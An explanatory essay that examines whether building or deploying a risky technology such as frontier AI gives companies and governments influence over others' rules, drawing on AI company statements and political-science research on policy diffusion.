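# Does taking part in a risky technology buy influence over how others regulate it?

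## What is the claim that taking part buys influence?

When companies and governments decide how to treat a technology they consider dangerous, supporters of this claim argue that those who build, sell or deploy it gain a say over the rules everyone else follows, and that those who stay out give up that say. The argument could apply to any hazardous technology, from nuclear reactors to engineered crops. Its fullest recent statements are about artificial intelligence (AI), where some of the leading developers warn that their own products could cause a catastrophe.

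Participation means building, selling or deploying a risky technology, whether or not the participant also regulates it. Abstention means choosing not to do so when one could, so a country without the money or engineers for a reactor is not abstaining. A ban is a legal prohibition on a technology or one of its uses. An early adopter is a government or company that introduces a rule before most others do, whether or not it uses the technology. Influence means causing somebody else to act differently than they otherwise would have. Political scientists call it policy diffusion when one government's policy choice changes the likelihood that another makes the same choice.

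### The company version

Applied to companies, the claim is that a careful frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable models of its time, sets norms that rivals and lawmakers then follow. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, made an early form of this claim in its 2018 Charter. It wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of capabilities to deal with AI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It did not explain how being at the cutting edge would give it influence.

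Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since described how taking part could bring influence, through what he calls a "Race to the Top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, responsible practices attract talented staff and push rivals to match, and public analyses of risk improve society's oversight. His most concrete example is hiring. When a candidate joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such conversations those companies become much more interested in the practice. He argues that if Anthropic behaves this way, the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be if the company did not exist.

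The commercial side of the argument is most explicit in *Claude's Constitution*, a text that Anthropic uses to train its models. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that commercial success gives the company a greater impact on "policy issues and industry norms". They call Anthropic's position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

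They refer readers to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) for the reasoning behind that bet, but that document makes a different and narrower case, mainly about access for research. Anthropic argued that many serious dangers might appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to develop such models in-house because outside access does not allow the necessary experiments. It promised much less on policy. It aimed to give policymakers and researchers "insights and tools", and if safety turned out to be unsolvable, it would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could act. The closest it came to a claim about rivals was to say that other developers might invest more in safety if they saw that alignment research makes models more valuable. Anthropic did not argue in 2023 that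 its market position would let it set industry norms or shape the law, but by January 2026 it was giving that as a reason to want commercial success.

### The state version

Governments and some companies make a similar argument about countries, that those leading in a technology write its rules. Anthropic states on its policy page that the political systems behind the most advanced AI "will shape the rules and norms that govern it", including whether it is safe and whose interests it serves.

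Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition between the United States and China, develops the point by describing two futures. In one, Washington tightens its controls on chip exports, American developers keep a large lead, and democracies set the norms for AI. In the other, Chinese developers catch up and authoritarian governments set the norms. The paper groups together several distinct benefits of a lead. The leader's norms spread, and the leader bargains from a stronger position, since a lead "augments our ability to influence AI safety in China and elsewhere". A comfortable lead also reduces the pressure to release models hastily. This last benefit concerns the leader's own conduct rather than its influence, and it could be real even if no other country copied anything.

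The White House made the claim bluntly in its 2025 *AI Action Plan*: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". The National Security Strategy of the same year extends the ambition to biotechnology and quantum computing. According to ANSI's *US National Security Strategy Released* (2025), the administration wants American technology and standards in all three fields to "drive the world forward". Both key terms in the Action Plan's claim are ambiguous. An "ecosystem" includes developers, users and paying customers, and it is unclear which of them is supposed to produce the influence. A "standard" may be a technical specification that lets products work together, with no bearing on safety.

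Matt Clifford made a version of this claim for Britain, a middle power, in the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which ministers had commissioned him to write. He urged the country to become "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions at the frontier, partly for economic reasons and partly for influence over the "values, safety and governance" of future AI. A new state unit would offer companies investment, sites for computing, valuable public data and help with recruiting from abroad. In return, it would secure economic benefits for Britain and influence over the governance of frontier AI.

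### Where the claim can fail

The company and state versions depend on the same chain of steps:

1. Taking part gives the participant expertise, status, bargaining power or access to decision-makers.
2. These assets change the rules that others adopt.
3. The rules reduce risk.
4. The reduction exceeds the risk that taking part adds.

Participants plausibly gain assets by taking part. Anthropic describes itself as having a "front-row seat", submits its models to American and British government evaluators before release, and has supplied Claude to all three branches of the US government. A seller can also practise conditional supply, which means providing a technology only to those who accept set rules. It is less clear how far these assets depend on taking part. A university can have expertise without taking part, and a government with many rich consumers has bargaining power over foreign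 firms even if it has none of its own.

Using an asset to change a rule is harder, as Anthropic's experience illustrates. In 2023 the company published a safety framework, a policy that ties stronger safeguards to more dangerous model capabilities. It hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, such as the ability to support the production of a biological weapon from start to finish, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Two and a half years later, Anthropic (2026) reported that this mostly had not happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the same tests could not establish that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. The company concluded that its own uncertainty made "a weak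 external case" for joint action. It had about as much access to frontier models as anyone could have, but that access did not produce the evidence needed to persuade others.

For states, the claim is doubtful because norms may not spread along with products. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the assumption that they do in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who point out that American internet technology did not liberalise China, Russia or Iran, and see no better reason to expect Chinese infrastructure to make other governments repressive. Ding also mentions that Perplexity, an American AI start-up, offered its subscribers a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that had been trained further to remove the censorship. This is a small case, but it suggests that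 adopters can use a technology without accepting the norms built into it.

A company that others watch closely can weaken norms as well as strengthen them. When Anthropic loosened parts of its framework in 2026, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, worried in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change "as an excuse to weaken their commitments".

Even a rule that spreads widely may do little about the danger. Anthropic believes that the principles behind its framework and similar ones helped inform laws in California and New York and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, all of which lead frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. But Anthropic writes on its policy page that transparency is "not sufficient" against the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control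 over AI systems.

Any influence gained must be weighed against the risk that taking part adds, which the participants themselves concede is real. Amodei writes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anthropic had acknowledged the same tension in 2023. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and held it back from the public until the gap between it and the best public systems had narrowed. The size of the added risk depends heavily on whether powerful AI is coming regardless. A careful company adds little risk if another developer would have done the same work a month later, but a great deal if its talent and money bring the whole field forward by a year. It is also unclear whether a bigger lead is safer. Ding cites a model of technology races by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors can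 increase or reduce safety, depending on how capable the teams are.

Suppose, for illustration, that taking part yields a useful asset with probability 0.8, that the asset then changes other people's rules with probability 0.5, and that those rules work with probability 0.5. The whole chain then succeeds one time in five (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2). Participation adds risk whether or not the chain succeeds, so to break even on average, rules that work must remove five times as much risk as participation adds. This doesn't settle whether a company should build AI, because the argument from research access could justify building it even if participation gave the company no influence.

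### Using a technology and regulating it

A government can use a technology without regulating it, or the reverse. The table sorts four governments by whether they have leading frontier AI developers on their territory and whether they have a law aimed at such developers.

| | Regulates frontier AI | Does not regulate frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Home to leading developers** | California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters and where the law known as SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish risk frameworks | The US federal government in 2025, which wanted the most powerful AI in the world and fewer rules |
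| **Not home to leading developers** | The European Union, whose AI Act covers models that mostly come from abroad | New Zealand in 2025, with no frontier developer and no dedicated AI law |

The federal entry reflects *America's AI Action Plan*, in which the White House listed "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" first among its measures for innovation and also planned to export American AI and standards. The European entry is a rough fit, because Europeans use AI every day and the French company Mistral builds large models. Nuclear power in Austria is a clearer example of regulating a technology without using it, because Austrian law has prohibited nuclear power stations since 1978.

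Most anecdotes about influence come from the top left cell of the table, so they prove little. If another legislature copies California, it may be because the leading companies are there and Californian officials know them well, or because California wrote a usable text early. The size of California's market is a third possible reason, which the table leaves out. Anthropic's account of itself has the same problem, because the company builds frontier models and was also the first to publish a safety framework. If that framework shaped laws, the reason may be the models or the document itself, and only a comparison with someone who had one without the other could show which.

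### Influence over uptake and influence over design

People who argue about influence often have different effects in mind. One is influence over uptake, meaning whether others use the technology at all. The other is influence over design, meaning the rules under which others use it once they have decided to.

Frontier companies mostly seek influence over design. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. His proposed limits on the speed of AI progress also concern design, because developers would keep building. He does not seek influence to reduce uptake, and in the November essay he describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

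Participants also affect uptake, usually by increasing it. They show that the technology works, train people who go on to work elsewhere, and sell to customers who would otherwise have gone without. Total risk is roughly the number of users multiplied by the risk from each, so a participant who halves the risk per user but doubles the number of users leaves the total unchanged. In theory, a government that bans the technology may persuade some others to stay out by its example, but it has little to offer those who go ahead. Counting how many countries copied a participant's safety rules measures the improvement in design but omits the added risk from wider uptake.

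### What would count as evidence

The most informative comparison would be between two early adopters of similar rules, with markets of similar size, only one of which uses the technology. If others copy the user's rules more often, that supports the claim. Influence that grows when an actor enters a field and fades when it leaves would also support it. Amodei in effect predicts such a pattern, since he holds that the race to the top still works for a company that is behind, but less powerfully. Documentary evidence of copying would help too, especially where the followers borrowed specific wording or accepted a real burden to comply.

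Some common kinds of evidence deserve little weight. A seat at a meeting gives access, which is only the first step toward influence. Similar rules may have a common cause, such as an accident that alarmed everyone at once. Steven Adler (2025) notes in *Don't rely on a race to the top* that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's, and many other things could have prompted Meta to act in that time. Amodei's hiring story comes from an interested party. To test it, someone would have to find out whether the rival companies changed the practice, what they gave up to do so, and whether they had already planned the change.

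Several findings would count against the claim. Other governments might copy those that never used a technology, or that banned it, as often as they copy comparable users. Rivals might adopt a participant's rules only where complying required almost nothing of them. Participants might use their access to weaken the law. They might also regularly relax their own standards to keep up with competitors, which would mean that the competitors were influencing them.

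## How do one government's rules reach another?

Whether users of a technology have more influence than abstainers depends partly on why governments copy each other. Political scientists usually give four reasons: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) use these terms in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy. Their 2007 review, *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, sorts research from four disciplines into much the same groups.

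All four explain policy diffusion. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi 2012) distinguishes this process from convergence, which is an outcome, and notes that diffusion can happen without making countries' policies more alike.

### Learning

A government learns from another when the results of a policy abroad change its beliefs about what the policy would do at home. The foreign choice only provides information and doesn't change what the government would actually gain or lose from the policy.

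Economists describe this as Bayesian updating, in which a government starts with a probability for each possibility and revises it as evidence arrives. For example, a government might give equal weight to two views of a foreign safety rule: that it leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, or that it leaves a 1 in 100 chance. Twenty years without an accident would be 98% likely on the first view (0.999²⁰) and 82% likely on the second (0.99²⁰), so a clean record raises the government's confidence in the first view only from 50% to about 55% (0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.82)). If there is at least one accident, that confidence falls to about 10% (0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.18)). When the main danger is a rare disaster, other governments therefore learn much less from a careful user's success than they would from its failure.

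Governments have little time to collect evidence, so they learn from neighbours, countries they already talk to, or a few famous successes. Gilardi cites Katharina Füglister's study of health policy in Swiss cantons, which found that shared intergovernmental institutions improved the cantons' capacity to learn from one another. Governments can also weigh evidence selectively. In the 2006 symposium, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found that rich countries cutting their public workforces paid attention to evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped it. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons, summing up a later collection of such studies, concluded that textbook learning requires more information and better inference than governments can manage.

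Governments can learn from an early adopter only if they can see its results. Only a user can show how a technology behaves under a given rule, so a government that has decided to build nuclear reactors can learn little about licensing them from Austria, which bans them. Austria does provide evidence of what a country gives up by doing without reactors. A participant's bad results can also affect uptake, since an accident may persuade other governments not to adopt the technology, but this is not the influence a participant hopes to gain.

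### Competition

Competition changes what a government stands to gain or lose. While rival countries tax and regulate at similar levels, firms have little reason to move, and the governments can all keep those levels high. When one government cuts a tax or drops a rule, investors start to favour it, or its rivals fear that they will. The rivals then follow, even if they preferred the old policy. This can happen whether or not the change is good for business, as long as investors believe it is.

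Corporate tax is the standard example. The United States introduced a more market-friendly system in 1986. Duane Swank, another contributor to the symposium, found that countries with similarly liberal market economies followed it most closely, and attributed this to competition with the United States for investment. He did not find that competition drove change in the more coordinated economies of northern Europe, where foreign investment depended less on the American market.

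Governments may also compete for foreign investment by accepting obligations to investors. Under a bilateral investment treaty, a government promises to protect investors from the other country and usually lets them take disputes to international arbitration. Developing countries had jointly resisted an older legal principle that required "prompt, adequate, and effective payment" for seized property, but one by one they signed treaties that gave investors even broader protection. New treaties rarely exceeded twenty a year before the mid-1980s but averaged more than a hundred a year in the 1990s. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons (2006), in *Competing for Capital*, found that potential host countries were more likely to sign when their competitors for investment had done so. They took no position on whether this competition helped the host countries develop.

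According to Simmons and colleagues, competition can spread a policy only if the policy affects trade or investment, the effects appear within a few years, and governments know who their competitors are. Those competitors are usually countries in a similar economic position, so a small state may care more about another small state's rules than about a superpower's.

A government that takes part in a risky technology often has an industry that could move, so it can affect other countries' rules through competition, but that competition may weaken safety. If it loosens its rules, rivals may have to loosen theirs. If it tightens them, firms may leave for countries that then have a good reason not to follow. Strict rules spread through competition only when they attract business, as investment treaties were meant to do. Strict rules might attract it because customers trust products made under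 them. A government that abstains usually has less influence, because it leaves the industry to others. But if its consumers buy a great deal from abroad, foreign producers may adapt to its rules to keep their sales. The Brussels Effect, the spread of European Union rules to firms and legislatures elsewhere, also depends on market size.

### Emulation

In emulation, a government copies a policy because respected or similar countries have it, without good evidence that it works. According to the sociologists who developed this idea, policymakers believe they are choosing the best practice but can't reliably tell which policy is better. They rely on prevailing ideas about what a modern state does. Governments sometimes copy a powerful country. They also follow countries that share their language, religion or history, and they listen to experts who present a policy as the accepted solution.

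John Meyer and colleagues found that countries of every political system and income level expanded mass schooling between 1950 and 1970. Such copying can be shallow. Simmons and colleagues cite a study by Strang and Patricia Chang, which found that many countries ratified International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights, but that the treaties led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. A government could likewise copy a licensing law for a dangerous technology without having inspectors to enforce it, so a count of countries that adopted the law would not show how many enforce it.

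Investment treaties changed in a similar way around 2000. In 2001 France paid for a round of negotiations that produced 42 treaties, many of them between poor, heavily indebted African countries with little capital to invest in each other. Elkins and colleagues acknowledge that their theory of competition does not easily explain such agreements, and suggest that political or sociological explanations may fit better. They had found little evidence of emulation in the earlier decades.

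Governments emulate an early adopter only if it has status. Participation can supply some of it, because mastering a difficult technology impresses people and because a participant can train other countries' specialists. Economists at the University of Chicago, for example, taught many of the officials who later opened up Latin American economies. But Simmons and colleagues raise the possibility that the governments sent students to Chicago because they already favoured free markets. The training would then be a result of that preference, not its cause, and the same could be true when engineers go abroad to study reactors.

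Status has many other sources, including wealth and a reputation for good government, so others may also admire an abstainer for its restraint. How easily a policy can be copied also matters. Gilardi reports Kurt Weyland's distinction between principles, which set a general direction, and models, which specify a complete design. Models, such as Chile's privatised pension system, tend to spread without major changes, while a principle such as universal health coverage leads to varied reforms. A government that has used the technology for years is more likely to have a detailed model for regulating its use, though a ban is also a model, with less detail to copy.

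### Coercion

A government coerces a weaker one by attaching rewards or penalties to its choices. It may threaten force, offer or refuse money, or control information that the other needs. Loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) are a typical example. A government needs money, the IMF names the reforms it expects in return, and the government adopts them if it wants the loan more than its old policy. Countries that drew on IMF resources were much more likely to sign investment treaties, and they may have been under some pressure to do so. Even with these loans, it can be hard to tell whether a government wanted the reforms itself. The political scientist James Vreeland argues that governments often accept IMF loans because they want someone else to impose the conditions.

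Powerful countries can also leave others with little choice without threatening them. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber gives the example of Mexico, which liberalised its economy after the United States and Canada formed a free trade area. By acting on their own, the two larger countries had made it less attractive for Mexico to stay as it was.

Coercion works only if the stronger government has something to withhold. Conditional supply, which means selling a technology only to buyers who accept certain rules, is the form that depends most directly on taking part, since only a supplier can refuse to sell. A supplier loses leverage when another offers easier terms, and it has none over a government that doesn't want the technology. Most other forms of pressure don't depend on using a technology. When the European Union requires candidate countries to change their laws before they join,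 it relies on the value of membership.

### How well the categories hold up

The four mechanisms are useful labels but a poor theory. Researchers collected them from existing studies instead of deriving them from shared principles, and the set is uneven. Learning, competition and coercion mostly assume that governments calculate consequences, which leaves emulation to cover nearly everything to do with norms and identity. Only coercion is mainly about unequal power. "Learning" is also too broad, since it can mean either weighing evidence or deferring to a consensus of experts. "Competition" is too narrow because it describes only one response to policies that spill across borders. Governments that suffer from undercutting each other could instead agree on a common rule.

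In *Taking ‘Galton’s Problem’ Seriously*, Braun and Gilardi (2006) already treated the lack of a cohesive theory as one of the field's major problems. Gilardi doubts that coercion counts as diffusion, because it works from the top down and not between equals, but he includes it because much of the literature does. Simmons and colleagues concede that the mechanisms can be hard to tell apart, since governments may follow the IMF because they need its money or because they accept its ideas, and learning from a few familiar countries looks a lot like emulation. A more orderly scheme would classify cases separately by whether governments act on interests or norms and by whether they deal with each other as equals.

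Single cases are hard to interpret because the reasons for copying another country's rules overlap. If a country buys a French reactor and copies French licensing rules, it may have studied France's safety record, admired its engineers or accepted a condition of the sale. France's own use of nuclear power would help spread its rules in all three cases, but for different reasons, and its influence would not last in every case if a cheaper supplier appeared.

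### Technical standards

Governments also take rules from private bodies, a route that overlaps with the four mechanisms. A product standard specifies a product's design or performance, such as how to build a gas oven so that heat doesn't open a leak. Two private bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), produce about 85% of international product standards, according to Büthe and Mattli's *The New Global Rulers*. Compliance is voluntary at first. But members of the World Trade Organization must base their technical regulations on international standards unless these are ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose, so a committee's text can end up in national law.

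Everyone may gain from a common standard, but those whose existing practice matches it don't have to switch. Mattli and Büthe (2003), in *Setting International Standards*, start from a coordination game with this structure. Suppose two countries rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). If both use country A's standard, A gets 4 and B gets 3. If both use B's, the payoffs are reversed. If each keeps its own, both get 2. Once A has committed to its standard, B does better to follow (3) than to hold out (2), so the first mover gets its preferred standard. This works only if B wants a common standard. A government that would rather have no safety rule than a foreign one will hold out, whoever moves first.

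Inside ISO and the IEC, moving first means joining a committee early. Working groups settle a standard's scope first and then its details, and they don't reopen earlier decisions unless a draft fails outright. Each country has one vote at the end, when little is left to decide. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) reports a survey from 2001 and 2002 of firms in five manufacturing industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain, which received 1,385 responses. Of the firms that rated the reasons for their success in changing a draft, 73% in the United States and 79% in Europe called early involvement important or very important, far more than for any other reason. These are firms' own explanations, although firms that took part more often also reported more success.

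The same survey is evidence against the idea that the largest player writes the rules. American firms had a huge home market and included many of the biggest multinationals, yet proposed standards differed from their existing practice more often than from that of European firms. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to national institutions. A European country usually has a single standards body, which passes on news of proposals and settles a common position, while the United States has hundreds of competing organisations that share such news only with their own members. By the public enquiry stage, the last chance to change the text, 83% of European firms knew about a forthcoming standard that affected them, compared with fewer than 70% of American firms. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) reports the reverse in financial reporting, where American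 institutions are better organised and American interests tend to prevail. In their 2003 article, Büthe and Mattli called the role of these institutional differences "largely accidental", because countries had built their standards systems before international standards mattered much.

"Playing" here means sitting on a standards committee, not using the technology. The two are connected because manufacturers supply most of the experts and pay for their travel. Regulators, scientists and consumer groups can also join, but they are under-represented. Abstainers face a further obstacle because objections count only if they have a technical justification. A delegate can argue that a valve is too weak, but not that nobody should build the plant. Committee members therefore have influence over how a technology is designed but almost none over whether it is used.

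### What each route predicts

The table shows when a participant should have more or less influence than an abstainer over other governments' safety rules (design) or their decisions to use a technology (uptake). A participant's best opportunities for influence are in design, while an abstainer's are mostly in uptake. Several of the abstainer's opportunities depend on assets, such as a large market, that it would have even if it used the technology.

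| Route | A participant should have more influence when | An abstainer should have more influence when |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | Others have decided to use the technology and want to know which rules work | A user has had a serious accident, or the abstainer has done well without the technology |
| **Competition** | Its safety rules attract customers or investment that rivals fear losing | It buys so much from abroad that exporters keep the technology out of their products |
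| **Emulation** | The technology carries prestige, or the participant trains other countries' experts | Similar countries look up to it, or restraint has itself become a source of respect |
| **Coercion** | It is one of very few suppliers and will refuse to sell | It controls loans, trade or membership that others value more than the technology |
| **Technical standards** | Its firms join committees early and agree on a position | Its regulators or scientists join early while the participant's firms are divided, and the dispute is about design |

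## How do researchers detect influence, and who gets copied?

Political scientists usually look for influence by comparing when governments adopted a policy. If a government becomes more likely to adopt a rule after its neighbours, trading partners or political allies do, those governments may have influenced it. But similar governments facing similar problems also adopt similar rules independently. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart with statistical models, comparisons of wording and experiments on officials.

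### The yearly adoption model

Most statistical studies use a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state adopts a policy in a given year if it has not already done so. The data contain one row per year for each state without the policy, and a state drops out once it adopts. If p is the chance of adoption in that year, a simple version is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b × (the state's own traits) + β × (adoption by linked states)

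p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of adopting. The state's own traits might include its income, population and politics. The researcher decides which other states count as linked, for example those that share a border. Using the logarithm of the odds keeps p between 0 and 1, and it means that a one-unit rise in adoption by linked states multiplies the odds by e^β.

Suppose a state has a 4% chance of adopting a policy each year while its linked states lack it. Its odds of adopting are 0.04 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.042. If the measure of adoption by linked states goes from 0 to 1 when they adopt, and β is 0.7, their adoption multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2. The odds rise to 0.084, and the yearly chance rises to 0.084 ÷ 1.084, or about 7.7%. Over ten years, about a third of such states would adopt at 4% a year (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34), while more than half would at 7.7% (1 − 0.923¹⁰ ≈ 0.55).

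β describes only how much more likely a state is to adopt when states linked to it have adopted, so it does not measure the strength of influence.

### The same pattern without contact

Suppose there are two large groups of states that never communicate. Each year, states in the keen group have a fixed 7.7% chance of adopting the policy because their voters want it, while those in the reluctant group have a 4% chance. A researcher who can't observe what voters want treats the states within each group as linked because they are close together on the map. The researcher sets the measure to 1 once half of a state's group has adopted the policy.

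The keen group reaches that point after about nine years and the reluctant group after about seventeen. So in years 10 to 17, every remaining keen state has a measure of 1 and a 7.7% chance, while every remaining reluctant state has a measure of 0 and a 4% chance. A model fitted to those years gives a β of 0.7, the same as in the first example, even though no state influenced another.

A longer record would help, because data on the first nine years would show that the keen states' chance of adopting was 7.7% from the start and did not rise when their neighbours adopted. This check fails if something changes for the whole group at once. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, compare such cases to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain.

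The problem also affects research on learning. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two versions of a model in which governments try policies without knowing how well they will work. In one version governments learn only from their own trials, and in the other they also learn from each other's. The two versions produced such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting independently. Volden and his co-authors judged that systematic evidence of governments learning from one another was still limited after decades of study.

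Gilardi (2010) thought this verdict might be too pessimistic, though he agreed that learning had been hard to identify. He studied cuts to unemployment benefits in rich countries and how governments responded to the results of earlier cuts abroad. Right-wing governments were more sensitive to how the governments that made those cuts did at the next election, while left-wing governments were more sensitive to the effects of the cuts. This is better evidence of influence than the order in which countries acted, since a government deciding independently has no obvious reason to respond to other countries' results.

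### Finding out who gets copied

Researchers often use a paired version of the model to find out which governments others copy. Each row contains two states, and the researcher asks whether one moved towards the other's policy that year. Desmarais et al. (2014) point out that this approach assumes every state with the policy could influence every state without it.

Boehmke (2009), in *Policy Emulation or Policy Convergence?*, found that the usual paired model tends to severely overstate imitation, because any country that adopts a policy late appears to follow those that adopted it earlier. Suppose ten of 50 countries have a reactor-safety law. Eight of those ten run reactors, but only four of the other 40 do. If a country without reactors then passes the same law for its own reasons, the paired data show it moving towards eight of the 12 countries with reactors and only two of the 37 other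 countries without them. The model would therefore suggest that countries with reactors attract imitators, although the data show only that they tended to legislate first.

Boehmke's solution is to count only pairs in which one state had a policy that the other lacked and could copy. In the example, the new adopter has moved towards all ten countries with the law, whether or not they run reactors, so the reactor countries no longer appear more likely to be copied. He confirmed the bias with simulated data, and showed with state policies on pain management that the correction changes the conclusions. Any claim that other countries copy the users of a technology should hold up under this correction, since users often have a reason to regulate first.

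Even when researchers have established that influence occurred, they often can't say how it worked. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and recorded what each measured as a sign of learning, emulation or competition, but they left out coercion.

| What researchers measured | As a sign of learning | As a sign of emulation | As a sign of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
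| Success of the policy elsewhere | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Geographic proximity | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Membership of the same organisations | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Similar position in a network | 6 | 12 | 13 |
| Number of previous adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade flows | 2 | 4 | 5 |

A valid measure of learning has to include how well the policy worked elsewhere, but many studies of learning used other measures. Researchers treated similar positions in a network, such as two countries trading with the same partners, as a sign of learning, competition or emulation. One researcher could therefore report competition and another emulation from the same data. The difference matters here because a country usually needs an industry to influence others through competition, but they may copy a country they admire even if it has no industry. Later studies measured learning and competition somewhat more consistently, but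 not emulation.

Maggetti and Gilardi think standard models can reliably show that governments depend on each other, even if the models identify the mechanism only crudely. They recommend designing a study around one mechanism and measuring it well. Their view of the standard models seems too generous, because two groups with no contact can easily produce a positive β.

### Shared wording

Text can reveal connections that dates can't, because two governments are unlikely to write the same long sentence independently. One method lists every sequence of, say, ten consecutive words in each document and counts the sequences that two documents share. Light editing breaks up these sequences, so researchers also use software that represents each sentence's meaning as a list of numbers. They then score how similar two lists are, with identical sentences scoring 1.

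In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (November 2026), Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues applied both methods to AI guidance for schools from 35 American states and Puerto Rico. They found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 shared sentences with a similarity of at least 0.98. The phrase count overstates the number of separate borrowings, because one copied 100-word passage contains 91 overlapping ten-word phrases.

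Neither measure shows who copied whom. If two states share a paragraph, either may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third source. Utah and West Virginia, for example, both adapted a template from TeachAI, a nonprofit launched with help from Code.org, which promotes computer science lessons. Wyoming used the template word for word. Publication dates can sometimes show which document came first, but 72% of the documents had no version history, and the researchers compared only the latest versions.

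Citations show which state is referring to which, so Memon and colleagues also counted those. They found 61 cases of one state citing another's guidance or resources. In 53 of them, the state merely listed the other's work in a footnote, reference list or list of resources. In only eight did the state acknowledge borrowing, as when Wisconsin presented material "borrowed from" Washington. Most of the citations were to a few states that had published early, including Oregon, North Carolina and Washington, whose guidance Memon had helped to write. By comparison, 28 of the 36 jurisdictions cited TeachAI.

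Publishing early wasn't enough to get a state cited widely. California was the second state to publish and is home to several leading AI developers, but only four states cited it. Washington, where Microsoft has its headquarters, was cited much more often, so hosting the industry doesn't explain who got cited in this small sample. TeachAI's reach suggests that a ready-made text can spread more widely than any government's work. Memon and colleagues suspect that education departments relied on outside groups because they lacked time, money and technical expertise.

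### Who copies whom among American states

DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, provide the broadest evidence on who copies whom. They traced 602 policies, on subjects from guns to voting, across the 48 contiguous states from the 1950s to 2020. Larger and richer states were not among the first to adopt new policies more often than other states, which is evidence against the idea that innovation depends on a government's resources. California ranked highest, with the much smaller Connecticut close behind, while Texas and Florida were in the middle. A more urban population was the only demographic trait that predicted innovation. Since 1990, Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states have each been more likely to introduce policies that other states with the same leaning later adopt.

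Researchers studying how policies spread used a hazard model with several kinds of link between states. For each state, they compared adoption among the third of states most similar to it with adoption across the country. For party control, they used all the states with the same party in charge instead of the most similar third. The measure runs from −1, when similar states have adopted much less than expected by chance, to +1, when they have adopted much more. If 16 states have a policy and five of them are in the most similar third, the measure is about 0. If ten of them are, it is almost 1.

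The table gives the estimates of β by decade. The party-control figures apply to states where one party holds the governorship and both houses of the legislature.

| Linked states | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographically close | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Similar population and economy | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Similar Republican vote share | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
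| Same party in control | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Estimates for single decades are noisy, but from 1950 to 2000, geographic proximity and similar policy preferences among voters were the best predictors of which states copied each other. Since 2000, the best predictor has been party. If a state starts with a 5% chance of adopting a policy each year, a β of 0.64 means the chance rises to about 9% when the measure for same-party states goes from 0 to 1. In a simulation of a policy that California introduces in 2000, the policy spreads mainly through the West under the patterns of the 1990s. Under the patterns of the 2010s, it spreads mostly to Oregon, Washington and the Northeast, and nearby Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it.

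Policies have also spread faster since 2000, and the average policy now has more adopters after ten years. The share of policies with 11 to 20 adopters at that point has grown and the share with ten or fewer has shrunk, but the share with more than 20 has not changed. Policies now seem to move quickly through one party's states and then slow down.

To check whether party control simply reflects what voters want, DellaVigna and Kim added survey measures of voters' policy preferences. They also added figures on migration between states, which may track the flow of information. With both included, the β for vote share since 2000 fell from 0.41 to 0.29, but the β for party control barely moved, from 0.58 to 0.55. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, illustrates the growing role of party. When states first joined in the 1960s, their politics did not predict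 who would join early. From 2014, the federal government offered to pay nearly all the cost of expanding the programme, and mostly Democratic states signed up, even though Republican states had more people who stood to benefit.

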